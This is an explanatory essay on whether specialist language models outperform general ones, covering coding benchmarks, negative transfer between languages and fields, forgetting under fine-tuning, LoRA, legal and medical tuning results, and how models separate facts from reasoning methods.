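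Companies without a leading general model have continued to build specialised coding models. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes Composer 2, from the code editor company Cursor, as a model specialised for software engineering. According to Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, Cursor started with the general model Kimi K2.5, continued its pretraining on a mixture that was mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning in a close copy of the editor. The better the model predicted text after the first stage, the more it gained from the second. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the next version, Composer 2.5, ranked third on an independent index of coding agents in mid-2026 and first on a set of especially hard problems, and was one of the cheapest to run.

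By late October, general models were ahead on a harder test. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) asks whether a model's changes to real software are good enough for the people who maintain it to accept. It compares six models on the new test and on the previous version:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
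| SWE-2 (coding model) | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

SWE-2 fell from third on the old test to last on the new one. The new tasks come from more software projects and include more kinds of work, such as fixing security flaws. The model solutions also change 89% more lines of code on average. Two general models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder 1.0, also lost nearly half of their scores, so the more varied work may not be harder for specialists in particular. SWE-2 may instead be a weaker model that had been well prepared for tasks like those in the old test.

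The competitive coding models whose origins are public all seem to have learned from more than code. Composer started as Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.3-Codex had the knowledge and reasoning of GPT-5.2, and even the older Qwen2.5-Coder was trained on a mixture that included 30% text and mathematics. This doesn't prove that a code-only model would fail, because companies that can download a good general model for free have little reason to try training on code alone.

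### Why newer general models keep overtaking specialists

In law and coding, specialists led the general models of their time, but later general models caught up with or overtook them. Harvey's 2024 system lost its lead within a year, and GPT-5.3-Codex lost most of its lead within a month. The general models in these cases were newer and often used more computing power. In finance, BloombergGPT and GPT-4 came out at the same time, so release date can't explain GPT-4's advantage, but the difference in size might.

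The before-and-after comparisons are more useful. Training in the field made GPT-4 better at legal research, o1 better at programming contests, and GLM-5.1, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 better at legal work. But some of GLM-5.1's improvement, for example, might have come from training that rewarded care with documents in any field.

It is also hard to tell how much of a general model's success comes from its general training. GPT-5.4 is good at coding partly because OpenAI included the training behind its coding model. Harvey says it works with the developers of general models to improve the models' legal work. A general model that beats a specialist legal model may therefore have had a lot of legal training itself.

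These results give companies a good reason to build specialist models on the best general model available and to replace that general model often. They are much weaker evidence that expertise requires breadth, because almost every model compared had broad abilities. An exception was the conditional random field, which could only find names in financial agreements.

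## When training on one field damages ability in another

Companies that build specialists on general models count on the two kinds of training working together, but sometimes one undermines the other. Researchers call this negative transfer, meaning worse performance on one task because of training on another. To measure it, they compare a model that had the other training with one that didn't. If $L$ is the loss on the task of interest, then

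$$\text{transfer}=L(\text{task data alone})-L(\text{task data plus other data}).$$

A positive result means that the other data helped, and a negative result means that it did harm.

The damage also depends on what the researchers hold fixed. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models on 30 languages and varied the share of English. When they kept the total at 100 billion tokens, the loss on the other languages began to rise once English passed about 40%. When they kept 90 billion tokens of the other languages and added English, it could reach 60% of the total without raising that loss. In the first experiment, adding English meant removing text in other languages, so the loss probably rose because of the missing text rather than the English itself.

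Training a specialist model on many fields can make it worse at its own, because the fields compete for a limited number of parameters. A general model can also lose abilities when it is trained on one field, because the new training overwrites what it learned earlier.

### Languages competing for parameters

The best measurements of this competition come from languages, which are easier to count and separate than fields. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the "curse of multilinguality", in which adding languages to a model of fixed size eventually makes them compete for parameters and lowers performance on the languages with the most text.

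*When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023) tested how adding text in other languages affects a model's performance in a given language, using more than 10,000 small models and over 250 languages. When a language had little text, adding a moderate amount in other languages helped as much as adding up to 33% more text in that language. When a language had plenty of text, the added languages consistently hurt performance. Hernandez and colleagues found something similar for Python, where general pretraining helped most when code was scarce and could hurt small models when it was plentiful.

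Those language models had at most 45 million parameters. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters. In one set, they compared a model trained equally on two languages with a model trained on only one of them:

$$\text{transfer score}=2-\frac{n}{d}$$

Here $d$ is the number of tokens that the single-language model trained on, and $n$ is the number that the two-language model needed to reach the same loss. Half of the two-language model's tokens are in the other language, so the score is zero if it needs exactly twice as many tokens. This avoids counting displaced text as interference. Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped one another, but the average score was negative, both for pairs of languages that share a script (−0.23) and for pairs that don't (−0.39). The researchers measured 80 pairs directly and estimated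 the rest.

They also fitted a formula for the loss on each language when a model learns $K$ languages at once:

$$L=L_\infty+A\,\frac{K^{0.11}}{N^{\alpha}}+B\,\frac{K^{-0.04}}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of tokens in each language, and the other symbols are positive constants. The middle term is the loss due to limited model size, and the last term is the loss due to limited data. If a developer quadruples the number of languages without changing $N$ or $D$, the middle term grows by 16% because more languages must share the same parameters. The last term shrinks by 5% because the model also learns things from each language that apply to the others.

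To quadruple the number of languages a model covers without worsening its performance in any of them, a developer would need 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as many tokens in total. This takes about 3.8 times as much computing, whereas training four separate models, each covering a quarter of the languages, would take 4 times as much. By this estimate, the broad model takes almost no extra computing to train, but it takes more to run because it is larger.

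Other results differ on how serious the competition is. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) studied a narrow task, converting informal spellings to standard ones. On average, performance on a language peaked when the model learned two or three languages, and had fallen by about 40% when it learned 12. Each added language increased the total training data, so a shortage of data can't explain the drop. When the researchers capped the total, the drop was 52%. They could not tell how much of the drop came from fewer parameters per language, less practice on each, or direct interference.

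Foroutan and colleagues found that increasing the number of training languages from 25 to 400 did not significantly hurt performance. In a model with 3 billion parameters, the loss on English stayed at 2.678, and the average score on English tests went from 50.1% to 49.6%, a difference well within the margin of error. But the test was mild because English kept 40% of the training data throughout, 25 languages is already a broad mix, and the added languages were the rarest, so they took up little of the remaining data. When the researchers gave rare languages a larger share, the loss on English rose slightly, from 2.675 to 2.707. They attributed this to the models' limited capacity and the poor quality of much of the text in rare languages.

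*There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space in which a model represents meanings has to grow only logarithmically with the number of languages, which suggests that the competition is avoidable in principle. Going from 10 languages to 100 would take the same extra capacity as going from 100 to 1,000. The proof covers only the structure of that space, and the paper also found that performance did fall in practice. The fall depended on the data, the amount of computing and the evaluation method.

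Medicine and law probably compete less for a model's capacity than Finnish and Thai do, because medical and legal texts in English share a grammar and most of their vocabulary. If so, a large general model loses little by covering both. Longpre and colleagues found that the penalty for adding languages shrinks as models grow, so a small model has more to gain from specializing. This may help explain why very large general models do so well against specialist models despite storing so much else.

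A specialist model with enough data may still do better without broad training first. Longpre and colleagues compared training a 2-billion-parameter model from scratch on one language with adapting a multilingual model to that language. The adapted model was ahead at first, but the single-language model overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Few fields have that much text. Bloomberg's financial collection was large enough, but Lang1's hospital records were not. The crossover point could be very different for a field than for a language, and the researchers don't know why the crossover happens even for languages.

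### How fine-tuning overwrites earlier skills

Damage in the other direction comes from the way training changes parameters. Each step of fine-tuning moves the parameters $\theta$ a small distance in the direction that most quickly lowers the loss on the new data:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{new}}(\theta)$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the step, and the gradient $\nabla L_{\text{new}}$ records how the loss on the new data would change if each parameter increased slightly. For a small step, the effect on the loss for the old data is approximately

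$$\Delta L_{\text{old}}\approx-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{old}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{new}}.$$

Training on new data damages an old skill when the gradients from the two kinds of data have a negative dot product, which means they push the model's weights in opposing directions. If the dot product is positive, the model improves at both.

If a developer fine-tunes a general model on Python alone, the model can get worse at other tasks, such as following a story. Some of its parameters help with both tasks, and training changes them whenever that improves its Python predictions. The training data no longer includes stories, so nothing corrects the changes that make the model worse at following them. The extreme form of this is called catastrophic forgetting, which McCloskey and Cohen described in 1989. It can happen even in a network with more than enough parameters for both skills.

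Keeping some old data in the training mixture corrects the damage. Foroutan and colleagues trained some models on English first and added other languages later. The loss on English rose each time they added languages, then fell again as training continued, because English was still in the mixture.

### How much general ability a coding model loses

Another way to limit forgetting is to restrict how much the parameters can change. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original parameters alone and learns a small addition to them. For a table of parameters $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the new table is

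$$W_{\text{new}}=W+\gamma AB,$$

where $A$ has $d$ rows and only $r$ columns, $B$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $\gamma$ is a scaling constant. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank $r$ is 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. A higher rank allows more complicated changes.

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared this method with full fine-tuning, which can change every parameter. They trained Llama-2-7B, a general model from Meta, on programming or mathematics, using either billions of tokens of ordinary documents or a smaller set of questions and answers. They measured learning with short Python exercises or school maths problems, and forgetting with the average score on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science.

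The table compares full fine-tuning with LoRA at rank 256, the highest rank tested. For the questions and answers, it shows the models at points where they scored similarly in the new field.

| Training data | Method | Score in the new field | General score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python files, 20 billion tokens | Full | 26.3% | 54.5% |
| | LoRA | 22.4% | 61.7% |
| Programming questions and answers | Full, 8 passes | 49.7% | 44.6% |
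| | LoRA, 4 passes | 49.8% | 63.1% |
| Maths web pages, 20 billion tokens | Full | 29.3% | 61.8% |
| | LoRA | 20.2% | 61.6% |
| Maths questions and answers | Full, 2 passes | 64.1% | 59.9% |
| | LoRA, 4 passes | 62.5% | 59.9% |

Models that had trained on only a little Python scored about 65% on general tests, where guessing would give about 33%. Full fine-tuning on programming questions removed well over half of this advantage over guessing.

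The LoRA model learned to program equally well and kept nearly all of its general score. The other model's loss of common sense was therefore a side effect of its training method and wasn't necessary for learning to code. If coding had needed the parameters that stored common sense, the LoRA model should have lost it too.

LoRA had no such advantage in mathematics, where full fine-tuning on maths web pages taught the model much more for about the same loss of general ability. These pages caused the least forgetting of the four datasets, and Biderman and colleagues point out that they consist mostly of English sentences. Training on them probably let the model keep practising ordinary English, which Python files contain only in comments and names. How much a specialist model forgets therefore depends on how closely its new field resembles what it learned before.

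Later work found limits to how well LoRA prevents forgetting. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA generally forgets less than full fine-tuning, even when both fit the new task equally well, but can forget more if the training steps are too large. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that ordinary LoRA still substantially reduced earlier abilities. The researchers used data resembling the original training data to estimate which changes would do the most harm, then penalised those changes. This preserved about 4 percentage points of the earlier performance, but a stronger penalty made the model learn the new task more slowly or less well.

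### Legal and medical fine-tuning in 2026

Biderman and colleagues tested one fairly old model and measured forgetting with three tests. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained seven newer models for law or medicine. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and had up to 80 billion parameters. The researchers then used 28 sets of test questions to measure what the models could do, how they tended to respond, and how reliably they followed instructions.

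These are some of the average changes after fine-tuning for law, relative to each original model:

| Measure | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skills, including maths and coding | −4.3% | −11.3% |
| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% |
| Staying consistent over several turns of conversation | −16.6% | −10.2% |
| Covering the relevant points in an answer | −14.1% | −18.5% |
| Attempting a task when the request leaves something out | −17.5% | −54.9% |
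| Length of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% |

The Qwen models changed much less on most of these measures, but they had problems with other languages. After legal training, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on a broad knowledge test rose by 0.4%, while its performance in other languages fell by 16.4%. Someone who checked only the knowledge test would have missed this loss. Larger models did not consistently suffer less damage.

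The type of training mattered more than the field. Thede and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation, which shows a model pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable. Under matched conditions, the average loss of ability was under 3%, compared with 12.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. When they replaced the legal examples with the same number of general ones, the models forgot about as much overall, although different abilities were affected. This suggests that much of the damage came from further training of any kind rather than from specialising in law. Unlike the models in Biderman and colleagues' experiment, these had already been trained as assistants, so any new set of examples could disturb that behaviour.

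LoRA did not remove the trade-off here either. Higher ranks improved legal performance but caused more forgetting. Averaging the tuned model's parameters with the original's involved the same trade-off.

### A medical model that became worse at medical terms

Specialist training can even damage abilities within its own field. UltraMedical was worse at medical jargon than its general counterpart, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* compared the two on terms from patients' records, using two tasks. In one, the model had to choose the right definition of a term from five options. In the other, it had to decide whether a term in a record was jargon that a layperson would be unlikely to understand.

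The general model chose the right definition 76.1% of the time and UltraMedical 74.1%, a gap that could be due to chance. The difference was clearer in recognising jargon, where the general model scored 58.8% and UltraMedical 53.1%. Both did poorly on this task, since guessing would give 50%.

UltraMedical was wrong and the general model right on 368 items. In 367 of those, UltraMedical had labelled an ordinary term as jargon, such as "tablet" in a list of a patient's medicines. It was also overconfident. Medical training seems to have made it too likely to treat any word in a medical record as a technical term.

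To find out why, the researchers divided each model into components, which were its individual attention heads (parts that move information between words) and its feed-forward blocks (parts that process each word separately). A model's score for a possible answer is the sum of what its components contribute directly:

$$\text{score}=\sum_j w_j\,c_j$$

Here $c_j$ is the contribution of component $j$, and $w_j$ is its weight, normally 1. The components best at choosing definitions were largely the same in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.72. The top four were identical apart from their order. Removing the 20 best components from either model reduced it to guessing, and removing the components that mattered most in the other model had a similar effect.

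Because of this overlap, the researchers concluded that fine-tuning had re-weighted the model's knowledge rather than reorganised it. To test whether different weights would undo the damage, they kept all of UltraMedical's parameters fixed and used 1,200 examples to choose new values of $w_j$. Its accuracy at recognising jargon rose from 53.1% to 56.1%, about halfway to the general model's score. Most of the correction came from reducing the weights of components that favoured the answer "jargon". The same procedure made the general model slightly worse, since it had no such bias to correct.

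This is good evidence that part of UltraMedical's problem was a bias in how it used its knowledge, but the explanation covers only what components add directly to the answer. Fine-tuning may also have reorganised how components affect later ones. The two models also differed in their training data and procedure, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of medical content. The researchers tried to train a better-matched medical model, but the results weren't reliable enough to use.

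### What a lower general score means for narrowing

A lower score on general tests doesn't show that a model has lost the underlying abilities. A developer who wants a narrow model could train a general one on law until it was bad at everything else, but the model might still have its other abilities.

An automatic test could mark a fine-tuned model's answer wrong even when the model hasn't lost the knowledge being tested. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on contracts, then asks it to name the capital of Peru in one word. The model might name the wrong city because it no longer has the fact. But it might also write a paragraph about Lima because it has become worse at following instructions, or reply that the question doesn't give enough information because its training examples rewarded caution.

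Thede and colleagues' results include many changes of the second and third kinds. After preference training, the Llama models' loss in following instructions shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%, and their coverage of relevant points rose from 14.1% below the original models' level to 4.8% above it. The extra training may have retaught some of this ability, but it seems more likely that much of it was still there. Merging the German medical models with their original versions also partly restored their ability to follow instructions, but this is weaker evidence of what had survived because merging puts back some of the old parameters.

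Biderman and colleagues' scores are better evidence of a change in ability. Their tests compared the probabilities a model gave each possible answer, so it couldn't lose marks for refusing or for writing too little. Even so, a fact can stay in the parameters after the model stops giving it the highest probability. UltraMedical's recovery shows how badly weighted components can produce a wrong answer.

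A better test is to retrain the model briefly on related examples that don't contain the answer. The company could train its contract model on the capitals of other countries, then ask about Peru again. If it now answers "Lima", it must have kept the fact, because the new examples didn't supply it. Developers need a similar check after pruning, since further training can also bring back skills in a pruned model.

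It is also hard to control what a model forgets. The legal models' loss in knowledge and skills was mainly in maths and coding, which a developer might want to keep for calculating damages. Preference training also made some models refuse fewer unsafe requests, with a drop of 7.1% for Llama. A government that wanted narrow models for safety could therefore get a legal model that could still help with dangerous requests and was less likely to refuse them.

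## Whether reasoning, facts and skills come apart inside a model

Fine-tuning on law damaged some abilities far more than others, so a general model's abilities seem to be at least partly separate. If they are separate enough, a developer could extract the legal ability from a general model without most of the others. Michaud and colleagues end their paper with two accounts of what makes a model general, which have different implications for whether this would work.

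If a model is a large collection of task-specific circuits, its ability to sort a list in Python has little to do with its ability to conjugate French verbs, and a developer could in principle move the Python circuits into a small network. If it instead applies a single algorithm to everything, a small programming model would need the whole algorithm.

A model might also fall somewhere in between, storing its facts separately but using the same methods of reasoning on all of them. That would suit someone who wants a narrow legal model, because they could remove most of its knowledge of cooking and Roman history, though they would have to keep the reasoning.

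If a model's skills are separate, it should learn them from different training documents, and practice at one should do little for the others. If it uses a single algorithm for all of them, the same documents should help with many kinds of task, and getting better at mathematics should also make it better at medicine.

### Which documents teach facts and which teach methods

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the documents behind a model's answers. The direct way to measure a document's effect is to remove it, train the model again and see what changes, but nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents. They used an approximation called an influence function:

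$$I(x)=-\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(x)$$

Here $x$ is a training document, $y$ is the model's answer to a question, and $L(x)$ is the loss on the document. $H$ describes how the gradient of the training loss changes with the parameters $\theta$. The result estimates how much more probable the answer would become if the document counted slightly more in training. As a check, the researchers removed high-scoring documents from a fine-tuning set and trained the model again. Its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

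The researchers studied two language models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they scored 5 million pretraining documents against 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. One factual question was which mountain is the tallest in the world and how tall it is. The reasoning questions were simple mathematics, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line between two points or solving a linear equation.

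For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents included the answer to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, such as the year a particular library opened. The answers to many reasoning steps were elsewhere in the 5 million documents. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found steps worked out in documents outside the top 500.

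The influential documents for the slope questions showed how to calculate a slope. One was JavaScript code that finds the equation of a line. Documents with a method like this were among the 100 most influential for all 20 slope questions in the larger model and for 16 of them in the smaller one. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers, while documents that helped with one factual question mostly did not help with another.

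This is good evidence that the models learned these facts and these methods from different text. It fits an earlier finding that adding some code to a model's training data improved its reasoning but worsened its knowledge of the world. A developer who wants the methods might therefore not need most of the documents that supply the facts.

The results give less support to the idea that the model uses one algorithm for all reasoning. A document's influence on slope questions usually had no correlation with its influence on a different kind of reasoning question. The model seems more likely to use a collection of methods, with one for slopes and another for equations. Some kinds of text may support several methods, though. Code was influential for all three tasks, and documents from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, appeared near the top of the influence rankings about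 ten times as often as expected by chance.

The method could also have missed a shared procedure. It measured influence only through the model's feed-forward blocks and treated the attention heads as fixed, although Ruis and colleagues mention earlier evidence that some reasoning happens in attention heads. They also sampled only part of the pretraining data, so the models might depend on rare documents outside the sample. They think this is unlikely for subtraction and multiplication of small numbers, and they are probably right. But school mathematics has unusually clean methods, unlike tasks such as deciding whether a witness is lying, which nobody can write as a JavaScript function.

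### What mathematics training does to other abilities

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined whether improvement in one field spreads to others. They first tested more than 20 models that developers had tuned for reasoning. For most of the models that did well at mathematics, the gains had not carried over to other fields. Gains carried over better in models tuned with reinforcement learning than in models fine-tuned on worked solutions, and this held across model sizes and families.

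Those models differed in many other ways, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a general model with 14 billion parameters, on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate solutions written by a larger model. The other wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right.

| Test | Original model | After imitating solutions | After reinforcement learning |
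|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Coding | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical exam questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Common sense | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

The copy trained with reinforcement learning improved on every test in the table, although that training covered only mathematics. One would expect this if the tasks share some ability. But the gains were uneven, with scores rising by 26 points in mathematics and by fewer than 3 on medical exam questions.

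Huan and colleagues summarise the spread of the gains with a transferability index:

$$\text{TI}=100\times\frac{\text{average relative gain on the other tests}}{\text{average relative gain on mathematics}}$$

The reinforcement learning copy's index of 79.6 for other kinds of reasoning mostly reflects planning, so it doesn't show that most of the improvement carried over more widely. The index uses relative gains, so the rise in the planning score from 10.7 to 65.4 counts as 511%, while the medical gain counts as 7%. Some of the improvement may also have come from learning to work towards an answer and state it clearly, because the original model was a plain text predictor. Training a third copy in the same way on history questions with known answers would help to show how much of the improvement came from mathematics.

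The copy that imitated solutions got much better at mathematics and much worse at common sense and following instructions. Some of its lower scores may reflect bad habits rather than lost knowledge. The researchers asked the models to write an email to a boss announcing a resignation, then checked which tokens in each answer the original model would have ranked differently. They found 14 in the reinforcement learning copy's answer and 158 in the imitating copy's. The 158 included many uses of "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are common in long mathematical solutions, so the imitating copy had applied a habit from mathematics to an email.

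So mathematics training can help or harm other abilities depending on how developers do it, which neither picture predicts in its pure form. Reinforcement learning also changed the model's outputs far less than imitation did, which suggests it mostly taught the model to make better use of abilities it already had from general pretraining. If so, the experiment does not show that a model trained on mathematics alone would become better at coding or medicine, because that model might lack those abilities.

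### Reasoning without the medical facts

Medicine is a harder test of whether reasoning carries over, because doctors need facts they can't work out by reasoning. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) compares two related models with 7 billion parameters each. One is Qwen2.5-7B, a general model. The other was also trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, mainly on mathematics and code. The researchers gave both the same medical training, using about 40,000 questions.

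The second model did much worse than the general model, although it should have had a head start if reasoning were a single ability. After fine-tuning, it averaged 38.1% on five medical tests, while the general model averaged 52.8%. After further reinforcement learning, the gap widened, with the second model averaging 31.5% and the general model 60.0%.

To find out why, the researchers had GPT-4o split each answer into steps. They then scored the knowledge and the reasoning in those steps separately:

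$$K=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}c_i,\qquad G=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\left(P_{i-1}-P_i\right)$$

$K$ is the share of an answer's $t$ steps that agree with medical textbooks, with $c_i=1$ if step $i$ agrees and 0 if it doesn't. $G$ measures progress towards the correct answer. $P_i$ is a separate model's perplexity on the correct answer after it reads the first $i$ steps, so a useful step lowers $P_i$.

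After fine-tuning, the two models had similar reasoning scores, 2.25 for the one trained on mathematics and code and 2.35 for the general one. Their knowledge scores differed more, at 56.5% and 63.4%. This suggests that the first model reasoned about as well but from less accurate facts. The paper's explanation is that the first model's earlier training on mathematics and code conflicted with the new medical knowledge, which would be negative transfer. However, the reasoning average is not very informative, because nearly four-fifths of it comes from one of the five tests.

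Ordinary fine-tuning also moved the two scores in opposite directions. It raised the general model's knowledge score from 49.7% to 63.4%, but lowered the reasoning score by more than a third on average across medicine and mathematics. Some of that drop occurred because the reasoning score averages progress per step. Fine-tuned models wrote more redundant steps, which lower the average even if total progress is unchanged.

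Other results show that knowledge and reasoning are hard to separate. Reinforcement learning alone raised the knowledge score from 49.7% to 60.2%, although it rewarded only correct final answers and gave the model no textbook to learn from. According to the paper, the model had learned to avoid lines of reasoning that contained false statements. In one question about hearing loss after chemotherapy, a model trained only with fine-tuning blamed the wrong drug and wrongly explained how it works. With reinforcement learning added, the model chose the right drug, cisplatin, and avoided the error. It may already have had the correct fact and become better at choosing it.

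In another case, the model trained on mathematics and code made no factual errors but recommended the drug fluorometholone without considering ketotifen, which has fewer side effects. One could reasonably call this a lack of knowledge about ketotifen or a failure to compare the alternatives.

*Knowledge or Reasoning?* concludes that medical tests mostly depend more on knowledge than on reasoning, because accuracy correlated more closely with the knowledge score on four of the five tests. Thapa and colleagues, who sorted exam questions by type, thought that gaps in reasoning mattered more. Both could be right about small models. One false fact in a long argument can make the conclusion wrong, so a model may fail a reasoning-heavy question because of something it didn't know. The correlations in *Knowledge or Reasoning?* also come from only a handful of trained versions of 7-billion-parameter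 models, and larger models make fewer factual errors.

### A small model that looks things up

If a model can keep its ability to reason while getting its facts from elsewhere, a developer could try to pair a small reasoning model, which would need few facts of its own, with a large library. This model would be narrower in a useful way, because whoever controls the library would control much of the system's knowledge.

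Some evidence suggests that this could work for medical facts. MedGemma's advantage over the general model it was built on was no longer significant once both had the source material. In *Knowledge or Reasoning?*, the best version had a knowledge score of 64.2%, so more than a third of its steps did not agree with the textbooks. Letting it consult the textbooks would probably correct many of those steps.

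Access to a library would not correct every error a model makes. The model that overlooked ketotifen had made no false statement that a textbook could correct. HuatuoGPT-o1, a small medical model, answered fewer than half of the reasoning-heavy exam questions correctly, and it would probably still get some of the others wrong if it were given every relevant fact.

Looking things up also takes knowledge. A model has to notice that it is missing something, describe what it needs, recognise the right passage and apply it to the case. People often fail at this even when they already have the useful information. *Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026) describes a 1980 experiment in which the psychologists Gick and Holyoak had people read a story about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers down different roads at once. They then asked how to destroy a stomach tumour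 with rays that would also damage healthy tissue at full strength. Many participants did not use the story to find the solution, which is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions.

When the story was part of a supposed memory test, only 3 of 15 people found the solution. In another version, the experimenters told people to use the story as a hint, and all of them solved the problem. Kilov's explanation is that people need knowledge of a subject to recognise what kind of problem they face. Language models may not fail in the same way, but a small model with a library would face a similar difficulty, because nobody would tell it which page to use.

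Looking up missing knowledge works less well for common sense than for medicine. A textbook lists what diuretics do, but it is much less likely to include the fact that a woman facing a long coach trip might skip them because there may be no toilet. If a model had no information about coaches, nothing would prompt it to check whether they have toilets. A small medical reasoning model could therefore probably look up drug doses, but it would need to store a good deal of everyday knowledge itself if patients wrote to it directly.

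Another approach is to teach a model methods before it learns any facts. According to *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), ordinary pretraining entangles knowledge with reasoning because a model learns both from the same text. In the paper's experiments, models trained briefly on abstract, structured data with no meaning in ordinary language, then trained as usual on language, code or mathematics. The early exercises improved this later training in several fields and at several model sizes.

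This supports the idea that a model can learn some useful procedures without facts about the world. But the abstract data came before standard pretraining and did not replace it. A model trained only on abstract data still can't read a contract. A next experiment could give such a model just enough text to read one, connect it to a legal library, and compare it with a general model that has the same library.

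### Why good scores tend to go together

Recent general models typically do better than old ones at most tasks, including law, medicine and coding. One possible explanation is that a single ability lies behind all the scores. Some psychologists have concluded this about people, because those who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others.

The statistical version of this idea is a one-factor model. It describes the score of model $i$ on test $j$ as

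$$s_{ij}=\mu_j+\lambda_j g_i+\varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $\mu_j$ is the average score on the test, $g_i$ is a single number for the model's overall level, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the test depends on that level, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is whatever is left over. If the leftovers are small, then one factor accounts for most of the variation. Someone who knew a model's value of $g$ could predict its legal score fairly well from its scores in other fields.

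A correlation between different models' scores on different tests would not show that each model contains one general mechanism. Models differ enormously in size and amount of training, and both affect performance on nearly every task. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, cite results for three-digit addition in which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% right, one with 13 billion got 8% and one with 175 billion got 80%. If the same increase in size also improved translation, the scores for addition and translation would rise together even if the two skills used entirely different parts of the network.

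The formula from Nam and colleagues, who modelled skills that do nothing for one another, makes this exact. Suppose that a model's score on a test, $s_k$, is the proportion of skill $k$ that it has learned by training time $T$. Rearranging their formula gives

$$\ln\frac{s_k}{1-s_k}=c\,p_k\,T-\ln A.$$

The left side is the score expressed as the logarithm of the odds of success. On that scale, every skill's score is a linear function of the same quantity, $T$. If a group of models differed only in how long they had trained, one factor would account for all of the variation in their scores, even though the skills were unrelated.

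For example, let $A$ be 99 and let $c\,p_k$ be 2 for reading contracts and 1 for diagnosing rashes. At training times of 2, 4 and 6, a model would score about 36%, 97% and over 99% on contracts, and about 7%, 36% and 80% on rashes. The two sets of scores rise together only because both depend on training time, but a researcher who saw only these numbers might suspect a common ability.

To look for a shared mechanism, researchers have to hold model size and the total amount of training fixed, or change one ability and see what happens to the rest. Aryabumi and colleagues took the first approach, replacing text with the same amount of code, and Huan and colleagues took the second. Both experiments found that abilities did not all change together, which a comparison of ordinary models of different sizes would tend to hide.

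### Whether human experts have general intelligence

People are the usual example of general intelligence, so the argument about machines now includes a disagreement about how human experts think. Krakauer and colleagues distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. Intelligence, in their sense, means solving a broad range of problems with a few compact ideas, often by analogy. Their example is the inverse square law, by which a force or intensity falls with the square of the distance. Physicists use it for gravity, electric charge, light and sound. A pocket calculator, by contrast, has many capabilities, but nobody can adapt its method for square roots to a new kind of problem with a small change.

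They call this doing "more with less", and think language models mostly do more with more. They say a gifted mathematician is often rather bad at arithmetic and isn't a vast collection of calculators. They accept that language models may exceed people at many tasks, as calculators did long ago. But they see no proof yet that the models have emergent intelligence, and point to Anthropic research that found enormously complicated mechanisms behind even simple answers.

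Kilov replies that most human experts would fail this test too. He cites studies in which neurologists did badly at diagnosing heart cases, and radiologists were no better than other people at finding the hidden figure in *Where's Wally?* pictures. Expert accountants had more trouble than novices applying a new tax law that replaced an old one. Chess masters remember positions from real games very well, but most of this advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random. He thinks experts seem flexible because they have seen so many cases that what looks new to an observer is familiar to them.

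Kilov concludes that a system of millions of specialised modules, with few connections between them, could count as general intelligence. He calls it an archipelago of experts. He accepts that people sometimes carry an idea from one field to another, as with the inverse square law, but he thinks such cases are rare and that much of what looks like a gift for finding them may be luck.

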